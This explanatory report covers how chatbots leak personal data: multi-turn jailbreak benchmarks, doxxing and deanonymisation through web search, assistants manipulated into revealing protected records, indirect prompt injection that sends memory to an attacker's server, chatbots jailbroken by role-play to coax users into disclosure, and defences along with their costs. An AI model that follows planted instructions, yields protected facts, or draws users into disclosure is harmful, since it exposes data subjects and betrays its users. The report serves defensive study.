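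Two control experiments support the claim that the attacks succeeded because of the attackers' conversations. When the researchers sent the harmful requests directly to the targets, no target gave a top-scoring reply to more than 4.28% of them. When they used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker on a subset of the requests, only four of 900 replies got the top score. They conclude that advanced reasoning is essential to the attack, but a single non-reasoning model is weak evidence for that.

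The attackers needed detailed instructions, because a brief order to jailbreak the target didn't work. The researchers have kept their instructions private, but someone has to write such instructions only once, and a person with no particular skill could then use them.

The three judges' average scores agreed closely with the researchers' own on a sample of 100 replies, although the judges agreed only moderately with one another on the exact score. Hagendorff and colleagues could not confirm that the harmful instructions were accurate.

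### How the rules of a test change the result

Suppose a conversation with some model really succeeds with probability *q* within *N* turns. A judge reads every reply, recognises all real successes, and wrongly passes a harmless reply with probability *f*. The attacker gets *k* separate tries at each request. If the tries and the judge's mistakes are independent, the test will report a success rate of

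$$R = 1-\left[(1-q)(1-f)^N\right]^k$$

The term in brackets is the chance that one try yields neither a real success nor a false one. In a hypothetical example, the judge is wrong about one harmless reply in 100, and the attack really succeeds 5% of the time within five turns and 10% within ten.

| Rules | Requests that really succeed | Success rate reported |
|---|---|---|
| Five turns, one try | 5.0% | 9.7% |
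| Ten turns, one try | 10.0% | 18.6% |
| Ten turns, three tries | 27.1% | 46.1% |

The reported rate rises almost fivefold across the three rows, even though the model and the judge stay the same. Some of the rise is real, because persistent attackers succeed more often. The rest comes from the judge's errors, which are rare on any one attempt but have 30 chances to produce a false success in the last row.

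The Cisco rates are per attack, so they are more comparable to the rows with one try. There were about five attacks per conversation and five main strategies, which suggests the researchers tried each strategy once for each aim. If the strategies succeeded or failed independently, an attacker who tried all five against Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed about 45% of the time instead of 11%. The real figure is probably lower, since some requests are likely to fail whatever the strategy.

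Multi-turn success rates for the same model can vary widely between tests. Cisco's multi-turn attacks succeeded 23.50% of the time against GPT-5.2. Promptfoo, which makes security-testing tools, reported a rate of 78.5% in its *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* (2025), published the day OpenAI released the model. The same assessment reports 4.3% for plain requests and 61.0% for single-turn jailbreaks, so in Promptfoo's test, single-turn jailbreaks achieved about three-quarters of the increase over plain requests that multi-turn attacks did.

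The choice of denominator can also make a rate look small. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which people tried to control AI agents through instructions hidden in material the agents read. The organisers divided successful attacks by all chats started, including those that people never submitted as attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5% of about 12,000 chats, or around 60 successes. Cisco tested a different kind of attack, so its 11.16% for the same model doesn't contradict this result.

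Developers also choose prompts that make their tests hard. For its jailbreak test of GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed examples that all its models had consistently handled safely, and it found that some of the remaining errors were the grader's. OpenAI says that the error rates in another set of tests in the same document don't represent average production traffic. Removing easy prompts is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, since a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them, but it makes the failure rate depend on which prompts the tester removed.

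### Developers' tests of newer models

Anthropic and OpenAI have replaced the models that Cisco tested. The most detailed multi-turn results for a newer model are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which appeared in September. These are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's policy experts described fictional users, including their aims and tactics, and an older Claude model played them. Anthropic reported the share of conversations in which the new model behaved appropriately throughout.

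Anthropic ran each test both through the API with no system prompt and with the system prompt used on claude.ai.

| Subject | Appropriate conversations, no system prompt | Appropriate conversations, claude.ai instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

A few paragraphs of instructions therefore removed most of the failures. This supports Conley and Chang's warning that their results for bare models don't describe finished products. It also means the same model can be much less safe in an application whose developer wrote no safety instructions.

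A failure in these tests isn't necessarily a successful jailbreak. In the self-harm test, for example, the model should respond supportively as well as refuse to give dangerous information. Anthropic grades each subject by separate rules and says the scores should not be compared across subjects. It counts even partial help as a failure in a new test on influence operations, such as running networks of fake accounts.

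Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation and sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, though they described these failures as not pervasive. Its multi-turn results were about the same as those of the previous model, Mythos 5. Anthropic reached similar conclusions about Claude Sonnet 5 in June and Claude Opus 5 in July, comparing each with an earlier model. These cards contain little evidence that multi-turn safety was improving quickly over the summer of 2026.

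Attacks succeeded less often in an outside test with more of the safeguards in place. Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 in conversations about 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses. According to Anthropic, the attacker got useful information for two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. The test was part of Anthropic's cybersecurity testing, and Fable 5.1 has extra filters for that subject, so the overall 1% rate may not apply to others.

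OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. It bases this on its own tests and on jailbreak testing by people inside and outside the company. The improvement may well be large, but a comparison with an earlier OpenAI model doesn't show how GPT-6 Astra would do in a test like Cisco's.

### What the rates say about privacy

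Few of these tests ask for personal data. Hagendorff and colleagues' test covers seven subjects, including cybercrime, poison and weapons, but not privacy. The closest result that Conley and Chang single out is for "prompt extraction", or getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions. These attacks succeeded in 31 of 75 attempts (41.33%), with five attempts per model.

With so few attempts, the true average could be anywhere from about 30% to 53%, and it combines models with very different levels of resistance. More importantly, hidden prompts normally come from a developer and need not contain personal information. Conley and Chang also don't say what hidden prompt the models had or whether anyone compared the output with it, and a model without a hidden prompt can still invent a plausible one.

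Chang and colleagues also tried to make open-weight models leak training data, and found that success varied by model. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge is a serious problem here because it had no copy of the other models' training data. It could recognise a reply that looked like a leak but couldn't confirm that it was one.

Some benchmarks include a privacy category. *SafeDialBench* (Cao, 2026) tests models with seven multi-turn attack methods across six areas of safety, including privacy, which covers both disclosing private information and infringing on privacy. Attacks succeeded 52% to 70% of the time against most models, but those rates cover all six areas, and the models Cao names, such as GPT-4o, are no longer recent. Automatic judges agreed with human experts in 81% to 82% of cases. The models were better at recognising an unsafe request than at handling it or keeping to a safe position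 in later turns.

An overall success rate can hide large differences between subjects. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) tested ten models with Tempest, the attack that explores several branches of a conversation. Against one of them, MiniMax M2, Tempest succeeded on 10% of requests about violence and 70% of requests about privacy. This suggests that safety training can be much weaker for privacy than for more obvious dangers, although the result is for one model and the test had only 100 requests across all subjects.

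Even that 70% measures how often models help with a request, not how often they leak data. A request in a privacy category may ask for help spying on someone, which a model can give without knowing anything about the victim. The same limit applies to Anthropic's multi-turn test on "tracking and surveillance", in which Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 when it had no system prompt. These tests still matter to data subjects, because a model that helps a stalker can do serious harm.

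To turn a success rate into a rate of disclosure, one more factor is needed:

$$\Pr(\text{real data disclosed})=\Pr(\text{model answers})\times\Pr(\text{answer is correct}\mid\text{model answers})$$

In the 2023 attack on ChatGPT, the model answered 96% of requests for professors' email addresses, and about 4% of the addresses it gave were real. None of the recent tests measures how often the disclosed data is real, which depends heavily on where the data is. In Cisco's test, Claude Opus 4.5 gave in to 11% of attacks. If a model gives in to requests for personal data at that rate and has memorised the addresses of one person in 100, an attack on a randomly chosen person will disclose a real address about 0.1% of the time. If the address is in a document that the model has open, the model only has to copy it, and the rate could be close to 11%.

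More tries can raise the first factor towards 100%, and if the data is in the document, the disclosure rate will rise with it. If the model has to rely on its training, the rate will level off at around 1%, apart from lucky guesses, because more tries can't extract an address the model never learned.

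## What can leak when the chatbot can search the web or read private records?

An attacker doesn't need a jailbreak if the chatbot will look up the answer. In the spring of 2023, Li and colleagues also tested New Bing, Microsoft's search chatbot. They typed plain requests by hand, starting a new session each time. As in the ChatGPT test, they gave a name and a hint such as the person's institution.

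| Details requested | New Bing, plain request | ChatGPT, multi-step jailbreaking prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Professors' email addresses | 47 of 50 (94%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| Professors' phone numbers | 24 of 50 (48%) | 0 of 50 |
| Frequent Enron addresses | 17 of 20 (85%) | 37 of 88 (42%) |
| Rare Enron addresses | 3 of 20 (15%) | 0 of 100 |

The team also gave New Bing only an organisation or an email domain and asked it to list people and their email addresses. For two universities, 14 of the 21 listed addresses were correct. For enron.com, all 21 were correct, but for other domains in the Enron emails, only 3 of 10 were. When the researchers asked for more examples, later ones were more often repetitive or wrong.

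The phone numbers are the best evidence that these results came from search, because nobody can guess them from a name. New Bing also suggested much the same websites as ordinary Bing search. It found professors' own web pages, and some of the correct email addresses were personal ones outside the university's domain. A guess based on the university's email format would have missed those.

For the Enron names, New Bing found only pages that host the email archive, where most of the addresses were not directly readable. It did badly on the rare names, as one would expect if it relied on finding a suitable page. Its high scores for enron.com addresses are weak evidence for or against this, because those addresses are easy to guess. Li and colleagues couldn't turn off the search engine to test New Bing without it, but later researchers have run that comparison on other models.

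### When public details become a privacy problem

The professors had published their contact details so that people could reach them, and a student who gets an office address from a chatbot instead of a department website has harmed nobody. But one professor had written "[at]" in place of the @ sign, a common way to let people read an email address while stopping programs from collecting it. New Bing converted the address back to its normal form when the researchers asked.

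*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with contextual integrity, the theory that information stays private when it flows in ways that suit the setting it came from. The theory describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the terms on which the information passes. A university newsletter that announces a scholarship winner is an appropriate flow. If a stranger combines the newsletter with the winner's social media posts to plan a scam, the terms have changed, even though every source was public.

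Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, largely agree that a determined person could always do this by hand. They say their models use the same clues a skilled investigator would, but at a lower cost. This matters because the effort required was most people's main protection. Few strangers would spend hours investigating someone they had no particular interest in, but a program can do the work for a few dollars.

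In December 2025, the technology site Futurism tested xAI's chatbot Grok. Dupré reported in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that the free web version gave out accurate home addresses with very little prompting. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) reports that Grok returned correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of 33 people who were not public figures. Some of the requests were just a name followed by "address". Sherman connects the problem to data brokers, which collect and sell personal details. Most of these people presumably never chose to publish where they live, so the argument that excuses a search for a professor's office doesn't apply to them.

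### Building a profile from a name

Chen and colleagues built a program that starts with a person's full name and affiliation and searches public sources for more. They report that it compiled profiles with over 90% factual accuracy in less than 10 minutes and for under $3 per person.

They sort the results by how much the model has to infer. Some facts, such as an email address, are stated outright on a page. Others have to be inferred from a single text. In an example from earlier research, a writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, a detail that points to Melbourne. The most complex inferences combine sources that each reveal little. Someone might post a conference acceptance email with the name blacked out, then mention a restaurant near campus in a post that displays the city. If the city has only one university, the conference's public list of accepted papers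 may be enough to identify the author.

The 90% figure is the share of reported facts that were true, so a profile of 50 facts could still contain several false ones, and a reader has no easy way to tell which. The study also assumes the attacker starts from sites such as Google Scholar, and academics tend to leave more traces on the public web than most people.

### Putting a name to anonymous writing

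A model with web search can also work out who someone is from what they have written. Lermen and colleagues tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The team summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to a model with web search. It correctly identified 226 people (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. For most of the others it gave no name. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

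Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were easier to find than most anonymous writers. Someone who links an account to a LinkedIn page isn't trying to hide, and may mention an employer or home town more freely. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the same approach identified between 25% and 52% of them.

Lermen and colleagues also tried it on real interviews with scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. Of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the model appeared to identify nine correctly. Nobody outside Anthropic has the true names, so the researchers had to judge the matches themselves. An earlier attack on the same interviews had split the job into harmless-looking tasks to get past the model's refusals, but Lermen and colleagues didn't need to.

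In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) avoided the problem of unknown names by generating their own interviews. They found 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum for public question-and-answer sessions, collected facts from web pages those people had linked to, and had a model write anonymous interviews based on those facts. They then told 15 model set-ups to identify each speaker, and blocked search results from the forum.

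The five best set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Without search, three of the models still did so in 15% to 28%, using what they had learned in training. When the right person appeared in the search results, the models identified them more than 88% of the time, so the hard part was finding a page about them.

The models' own confidence ratings made the attack more useful. For the six strongest set-ups with search, 18% to 45% of all suggested names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those the models rated with high or very high confidence. An attacker with five candidate email addresses from ChatGPT in 2023 couldn't tell which was right. Here an attacker can largely use the ratings to separate correct names from wrong ones, although the ratings were much less reliable for some of the other models.

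The 47% success rate overstates the danger to an ordinary interviewee. Wen and Li wrote the interviews from facts on public web pages, so the matching evidence was already online. When they searched for the speakers in all 1,250 of Anthropic's published interviews, they verified matches for only 43, or 3.4%. The true figure could be higher, since some correct identifications would be impossible to verify, but it is probably much closer to 3% than to 47%.

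A model can find the right person and still refuse to name them. When Wen and Li added an instruction to protect privacy, some set-ups never gave a correct name but still retrieved material about the right person in up to 62% of interviews. The name was then in the model's context, where a jailbreak might extract it, though neither study measured how often that would work.

A model can identify the person behind anonymous records even when nobody asks it to. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave models anonymous records and other sources containing matching clues. When asked for an ordinary analysis that didn't mention identification, Claude 4.5 linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. When asked for the identity, GPT-5 succeeded in 19 of 20.

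The researchers also gave a Gemini model with web access 40 search histories that AOL had released in 2006 without users' names. For 10 of them, the model proposed an identity that the researchers could corroborate with public evidence. The researchers had chosen the 40 from about 1.6 million histories because they repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, so the 25% rate doesn't estimate how many of the rest could be identified. Identifying the person behind a search history also links them to any searches in it about illness, debt or divorce.

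### Assistants told to keep a fact private

Web search exposes people whose details are already public somewhere, while an assistant that works with medical records or a calendar has private information and a clear reason to share some of it. In *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025) used a test called Conversational Manipulation for Privacy Leakage to see whether a persistent questioner could get such an assistant to reveal a fact it was instructed to protect.

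The test involves three language models. The first is the assistant, which receives a task and one person's records, with each item labeled as appropriate or inappropriate to reveal. The second questions the assistant without seeing the records, and reviews the conversation before each message to choose what to try next. The third is given the protected fact, monitors the conversation, and stops it once the fact has leaked.

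In one scenario, the assistant represents a hospital and must answer an insurer's questions about a claim while protecting the patient's family medical history. In another, it schedules a job candidate's interview and must not reveal the candidate's confidential meetings or other interviews. Das and colleagues used synthetic records for 20 people in each scenario and allowed up to 100 turns. The assistant was Qwen 2.5 32B, a mid-sized open model.

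The researchers tested two kinds of questioner, one that planned several intermediate goals and one that chose a new tactic after every reply. They compared these with two attacks from earlier research, one that sends separate single messages and one that holds a conversation.

| Attack | Family medical history leaked | Other job interviews leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Separate single messages | 15% | 0% |
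| Earlier conversational attack | 55% | 0% |
| Questioner with a plan | 65% | 55% |
| Questioner choosing a new tactic each turn | 75% | 55% |

For the confidential meetings, both earlier attacks failed, and the two new questioners succeeded in 35% and 45% of cases.

The tests of gradual escalation left open whether fresh attempts would work just as well. Das and colleagues gave the single-message attack as many tries as the other attacks had turns, and it got the family history of only three people out of 20, compared with 13 and 15 for the adaptive attacks. This is good evidence that reading the replies and building on them helps, though the single messages came from a different attack method, which may have produced worse questions.

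The leaks came from manipulation, not from a general tendency to reveal protected facts. When the questioner had no hidden aim, the assistant usually finished its task within two to five turns and didn't reveal those facts. Questioners who had one generally avoided letting the assistant finish, because it might then have ended the conversation.

The questioner with a plan also did better when it ran on a larger Llama model. Against the same assistant, it obtained the family history in 55% of cases using a model with eight billion weights and in 90% using one with 70 billion. With 20 people in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The risk will grow if attackers get access to better models while the assistant stays the same.

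Leaks became less frequent later in the conversations. For the confidential meetings, the planning questioner's estimated chance of success per turn peaked after about 10 to 20 turns. Das and colleagues suggest the questioner may become less creative. Another explanation is that the easy cases leak early, so the conversations still running at turn 50 are mostly hard ones. Passing turn 20 therefore doesn't make a conversation safe.

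All these percentages come from 20 invented people and one old assistant model, so they don't measure how often a current commercial assistant would leak. But unlike most jailbreak tests, this one checks each disclosure against the true record.

### Leaks without a direct statement

An assistant can reveal a fact without stating it. In one test conversation, the assistant mentioned that a patient had a prescription for sertraline, an antidepressant, and the questioner correctly inferred depression. Das and colleagues call this implicit leakage. A check that searches the assistant's replies for the word "depression" would miss it.

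Suppose a company's chatbot helps colleagues arrange a work trip for an employee and is instructed not to reveal that he is on dialysis. A colleague asks it three reasonable questions about the trip. Assume that one employee in 1,000 is on dialysis. The table lists assumed values for how many times more likely each answer is for an employee on dialysis than for one who isn't.

| The assistant's answer | Times more likely if he is on dialysis | Chance of dialysis, given this answer alone |
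|---|---|---|
| His only free mornings are Tuesday and Thursday | 50 | 4.8% |
| He can't be away for more than two nights | 10 | 1.0% |
| He needs a low-potassium meal | 100 | 9.1% |

None of the answers reveals much separately. To combine them, the colleague multiplies the initial odds by each factor. If *D* is the possibility that he is on dialysis and *E*₁ to *E*₃ are the answers, then

$$\frac{\Pr(D\mid E_1,E_2,E_3)}{\Pr(\text{not }D\mid E_1,E_2,E_3)}=\frac{\Pr(D)}{\Pr(\text{not }D)}\times\prod_{i=1}^{3}\frac{\Pr(E_i\mid D)}{\Pr(E_i\mid \text{not }D)}$$

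The initial odds that he is on dialysis are 1 to 999, and the factors multiply to 50,000, so the final odds are about 50 to 1, or a 98% chance. This assumes the answers are otherwise unrelated, and the chance would be lower if they often occur together for some other reason. The assistant can't easily avoid the problem by refusing, because the colleague needs all three answers to book the trip.

To measure this kind of leak, Das and colleagues had the questioner guess the patient's mental health condition 20 times from slightly altered versions of the conversation. If at least 90% of the guesses agreed, the researchers took that answer as the questioner's prediction and counted a leak if it matched the patient's record. The questioner with a plan succeeded for 70% of patients, and the one that chose a new tactic each turn succeeded for 60%. These figures also include cases in which the assistant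 stated the condition outright.

Guesses can agree with each other and still be wrong. For one patient, the questioner's guesses reached 90% agreement on the correct diagnosis, adjustment disorder, but moved to full agreement on depression after a general discussion of depression. The questioner also made wrong predictions for every patient who had no mental health condition, because it treated general talk about depression or anxiety as a hint. A real attacker would have no record to check the guesses against and would believe some of these false diagnoses.

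### Instructions planted in what the assistant reads

In the audit, the attacker types directly to the assistant, because the assistant answers outsiders' questions about someone else's records. Most people instead connect a chatbot to their own email or let it remember things about them, and strangers can't type into their sessions. A jailbreak typed into the attacker's own account would normally reach only the attacker's data.

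To reach another user's data, an attacker usually plants instructions in something the user's assistant will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, which is called indirect prompt injection. It works because the model receives the user's request and the outside material as one stream of text and can mistake a sentence in the material for an instruction. If the assistant can also open web pages or send messages, the planted text may get it to send private information to the attacker. The user has only asked for something ordinary, like a summary, and may never notice.

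Yang, Na and Choi (2026) demonstrated the whole sequence on ChatGPT in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, using an invented birthday that they assumed was in the chatbot's memory. After the chatbot read a page they had prepared, the birthday appeared in their server's logs. Chatbots often refuse a plain instruction to leak personal data, so the sequence also included a jailbreak, which came from planted text rather than from the user. Indirect injection and jailbreaking are therefore different attacks that can be used together.

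Yang and colleagues showed that the attack is possible, but they don't report how often the full sequence works. They do report how often planted text redirected the chatbot at all. Their own method succeeded in 121 of 168 attempts, and an older one in four of 136. The rate depends on the method, and the far lower rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the public competition on planted instructions suggests that the model and the setting matter too.

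The security company Adversa AI found that asking Grok to summarise a web page could expose the user's name, location and chat history, and xAI had not fixed the flaw two months after Adversa reported it, according to a Korean news report by 송 (2026), *xAI 그록, 웹페이지 요약 요청만으로 이름·위치·대화기록 유출…6월 신고에도 방치*.

Planted text can expose the current session and any connected accounts, and if the chatbot has long-term memory, the attack may also expose something the user mentioned months ago. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Shakeel and colleagues that personal details a chatbot keeps between sessions can come out in unrelated conversations or reach an attacker.

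### Chatbots designed to draw people out

A chatbot can be the attacker's tool as well as the target, if whoever runs it wants to collect information from its users. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomised experiment with 502 people, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*.

The researchers built 12 chatbots by combining three open models with four sets of instructions. One set was harmless, for comparison. The others told the chatbot to ask for personal details openly, to give useful help first and then ask, or to respond with empathy and stories about other people's experiences while asking. All three models declined when simply told to collect personal information, so the researchers got around this by giving them a role to play. In this attack, the chatbot's operator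 jailbreaks the model to get personal data from its users.

Each participant talked to one chatbot about anything they liked and then answered questions about it. They learned the study's full purpose only afterwards, when they could withdraw their data. More than 90% of those who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed personal details. In a separate comparison, the team offered people a form that asked for details in return for a more personal chat, and only 24% disclosed anything. More than 80% of those who talked to a malicious chatbot responded to every request for data, compared with 6% of those offered the form.

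The chatbots that asked openly for personal information and those that gave help before asking collected the most, with no significant difference between them. The empathetic chatbots collected less, though still far more than the harmless ones. This social approach is the most effective, as the abstract claims, only if one also counts how little it worried people. Participants trusted the empathetic chatbots about as much as the harmless ones and saw less risk in them than in the other malicious ones.

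Trust also affected whether the information was true. The researchers compared some participants' statements with the details on file at the recruitment website and confirmed that 40 people had given false information. Of these, 33 had talked to a chatbot that asked openly or helped first, and four to an empathetic one. A simple count of disclosures therefore exaggerates how much more the two blunter approaches revealed about participants.

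Study participants most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health conditions and income. They were paid volunteers, who may have felt more obliged to keep talking than someone who finds a strange chatbot online. But the attack requires very little skill. The team changed only the chatbot's written instructions, and several websites let anyone publish a chatbot by writing instructions for it.

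### Leaks with no attack at all

Users' conversations can also reach other companies when the system is working as its owners set it up. In May 2026, Bekos and colleagues measured what 42 chat websites sent to third-party trackers, which are advertising and analytics programs. Twenty-five of the sites were general chatbots and 17 specialised in health, law or education. Nine sites sent users' exact prompts to trackers, and 21 sent conversation titles.

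Conversation titles leak because trackers normally record the title of each page a visitor opens, such as "Men's Running Shoes" on a shopping site. Chat websites often treat each conversation as a page and give it a title that summarises the user's question, so trackers collect that summary too. On 15 of the 21 sites, the same company received both the conversation's title or text and the user's email address, which was often scrambled but still worked as an identifier.

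Users of the nine sites are far more likely to lose control of a prompt this way than through a jailbreak, because it can happen during ordinary use. The consequences differ because the text goes to an advertising or analytics company, while the attacks described above can give it to someone who is targeting that user.

The researchers took their measurements from one location in the United States, using free accounts and accepting all cookies, so users elsewhere or with stricter settings may be less exposed. ChatGPT and Grok had been sending conversation titles to trackers, which they removed during the study. A legal chatbot also fixed its leak after the researchers reported it.

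*Tracking Conversations* (2026), a separate study of 20 chatbots, found that three of them, Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai, contacted no third parties. This is less reassuring for Gemini and Meta AI, because data that stays with a chatbot's owner doesn't count as going to a third party. Their owners, Google and Meta, were the two companies that received the most conversation data from the general chatbots in Bekos and colleagues' study.

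## Which defences reduce leakage, and what do they cost?

Developers can act on the training data, on the finished model, or on the chatbot while people are using it. Where they act limits what they can protect. Cleaning the training data doesn't stop a chatbot from revealing an address it finds on the web. An address in the model's weights stays there even if developers restrict access to medical records.

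| Defence | Data in the model's weights | Pages found by web search | Private records and chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing personal data or duplicates before training | Partly | No | No |
| Differential privacy | Yes, within limits | No | No |
| Unlearning | Partly | No | No |
| Refusal training on conversations | Until a jailbreak works | Until a jailbreak works | Until a jailbreak works |
| Classifiers that check the conversation | Partly | Partly | Partly |
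| Filters that detect personal data in answers | Direct statements only | Direct statements only | Direct statements only |
| Limits on what the assistant can open | No | Partly | Yes |

The first three also help users if the developer trains later models on their chats.

After their 2023 attack on ChatGPT, Li and colleagues advised developers to anonymise personal data or keep it out of training. They also recommended using a separate program to detect and reject harmful requests, and checking each answer for private information. The advice was sensible, but they didn't test any of it, and later work shows that most of it is harder to carry out than it sounds.

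### Before training

Scrubbing software searches the training text for names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, then deletes them or replaces them with placeholders so the model can't memorise them. It easily finds details with a fixed format, such as email addresses, but can miss descriptions that identify someone without naming them, such as a mention of the only dentist in a small village. Scrubbing also removes useful knowledge. A model trained on text without names would know little about authors or heads of state, so developers have to decide whose names to keep.

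Scrubbing also has to happen before a model first trains on the data, because scrubbing a later dataset can't remove what the model has already learned. Nakka and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on scrubbed data and found that asking only once per person still understated the leakage. Those models had already trained on the original Enron emails.

Deduplication software finds passages that occur many times in the training text and keeps one copy. This reduces memorisation because models mostly memorise repeated text. Removing the extra copies loses little useful training material, since they teach the model almost nothing new. But a model can still memorise a passage that appears only once, and deduplication may miss a phone number repeated on 20 differently worded pages.

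Differential privacy is the only one of these methods with a mathematical guarantee. Let *M* be the training procedure, and let *D* and *D*′ be two training sets that differ in one record. For any set *S* of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Under differential privacy, adding one record to the training data can hardly change what anyone can get out of the model. The parameter ε sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values making it stronger, and δ allows for a tiny chance that it fails. To provide this protection, the developer limits how much any single record can change the weights and adds random noise at each training step.

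Suppose a model that never saw a certain web page would output a woman's phone number with a probability of one in a million. Under differential privacy with ε = 2 and a negligible δ, training on the page can raise that probability to at most 7.4 in a million. However, this guarantee applies to a single record. If five records contain her number, the limit rises to about 2.2%, and with ten records the guarantee sets no limit. The real probability may be far lower, but that isn't guaranteed. Differential privacy also doesn't stop a model from guessing someone's email address from their name and employer, because the model can learn the company's format from other people's addresses.

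The noise added in differentially private training makes a model less useful. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained with an ε of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google said it was about as useful as models trained without the noise five years earlier. A company that wants to sell the best chatbot is unlikely to accept that loss of quality.

### Removing facts from a finished model

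In unlearning, a developer adjusts a trained model's weights until it stops producing the things it should forget. Model editing is a similar technique that changes a particular fact. Both are attractive because retraining a large model from scratch is very expensive.

It is hard to verify that a fact has been deleted, because a model that no longer answers the obvious question may still answer a differently worded one. In 2023, Patil, Hase and Bansal used editing methods to delete facts from GPT-J, then recovered them in 38% of attempts. They counted an attempt as successful if the right answer was in a small set of candidates. The facts were general knowledge, so the rate for private details could be different, but a failure rate this high gives data subjects little assurance that their information is gone.

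Unlearning also requires the developer to know what to remove. Someone has to supply each detail, such as a phone number, and the list of deleted details becomes another sensitive file that the developer must protect.

Some methods combine unlearning with refusal training. *TRACE* (2026) describes an earlier one, DOOR, which trains a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer and also makes the harmful answer less likely. This could make a jailbreak harder, but DOOR targets harmful answers in general rather than one person's details.

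### Training the model to refuse over several turns

Developers can also use whole conversations to train a model to refuse attacks. He et al. describe several methods. Developers can give the model examples of attacks with safe replies, or pairs of better and worse replies to compare. They can also train an attacking model and a defending model against each other, so that the defender keeps encountering new attacks.

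In principle, refusal protects data wherever it is, because the model does not disclose it. But the data is still there, and a jailbreak that gets past the refusal will expose it.

The evidence that these defences work is mixed. Nihal and colleagues found that defending a model against one conversation pattern did not protect it against others. Attackers can invent new patterns more easily than developers can retrain a model, so training on known attacks will probably always lag behind new ones. *TRACE* is designed to avoid this problem by training on single exchanges and comparing the model with a copy whose refusals the researchers have disabled.

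Training of this kind can make a model less useful. He et al. note that developers must mix attack conversations carefully with helpful ones, or the model will refuse harmless requests, a problem known as over-refusal. *TRACE* adds that safety training often lowers a model's general ability. He et al. also think current methods may miss the risk that builds up in the middle of a conversation, or respond to it with refusals so broad that they hinder ordinary users.

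### Why one message isn't enough

Many companies run a separate classifier alongside the chatbot to block harmful requests or answers. *Conf-Guard* (2026) points out that most of these classifiers work on single turns and can't use the conversation history.

A classifier that scores each message separately can miss a request for private information that is split across several messages. Suppose someone asks a chatbot with web search which nurses work at a small clinic, then which of them moved house recently, and finally which street it was. Together these messages ask for a nurse's home address, but people ask questions like the first two for ordinary reasons, and the last contains no name and could be about a restaurant.

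*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) makes the same argument about requests that an attacker splits across turns. It adds that the harmful instruction may be in a web page the chatbot retrieves, in which case checking the user's messages won't find it.

A classifier may not be able to identify a leak from the user's messages alone, even when it has all of them. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, point out that the same questions can be safe or harmful depending on the reply. If the chatbot answers the last question by describing the neighbourhood in general terms, it hasn't disclosed the address. A classifier that doesn't have the reply must either block a question that might be harmless or risk letting the chatbot disclose the address.

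An attacker can also split a request across separate sessions. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues conclude that a defender would then have to link the sessions and analyse them together. This would protect data subjects but take some privacy away from users, because the company would have to keep and analyse more of everyone's conversations.

### Adding up risk over a conversation

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, built a defence that needs no additional training. At each turn, a language model scores the user's latest message from 1 to 5. Two further checks look at whether the conversation is heading towards something harmful and whether the chatbot's previous reply may have helped. The risk score at turn *i* is

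$$F_i=R_i+\left(1-\frac{R_i-1}{4}\right)\sqrt{\alpha h_{i-1}^2+\beta r_{i-1}^2}$$

*R* is the score for the latest message, and α and β are weights. *h* and *r* come from the checks on the history and the previous reply, and are zero if those checks found no problem. The history counts most when the latest message looks harmless, and adds nothing when that message has the top score of 5. A rising or steady score over three turns adds a penalty. Once the total is high enough, the system refuses that message and every later one in the conversation.

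Ma and colleagues tested the THRD defence against two attacks, X-Teaming and Tempest, on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The attacks succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time without a defence, and between 0.2% and 4.0% of the time with THRD.

Much of THRD's protection came from its history check. When the researchers removed it, X-Teaming's success rate against Llama-3-8B rose from 1.6% to 26.1%. At the first turn, THRD stopped only 18% of X-Teaming attacks on Qwen and 29% of those on Llama.

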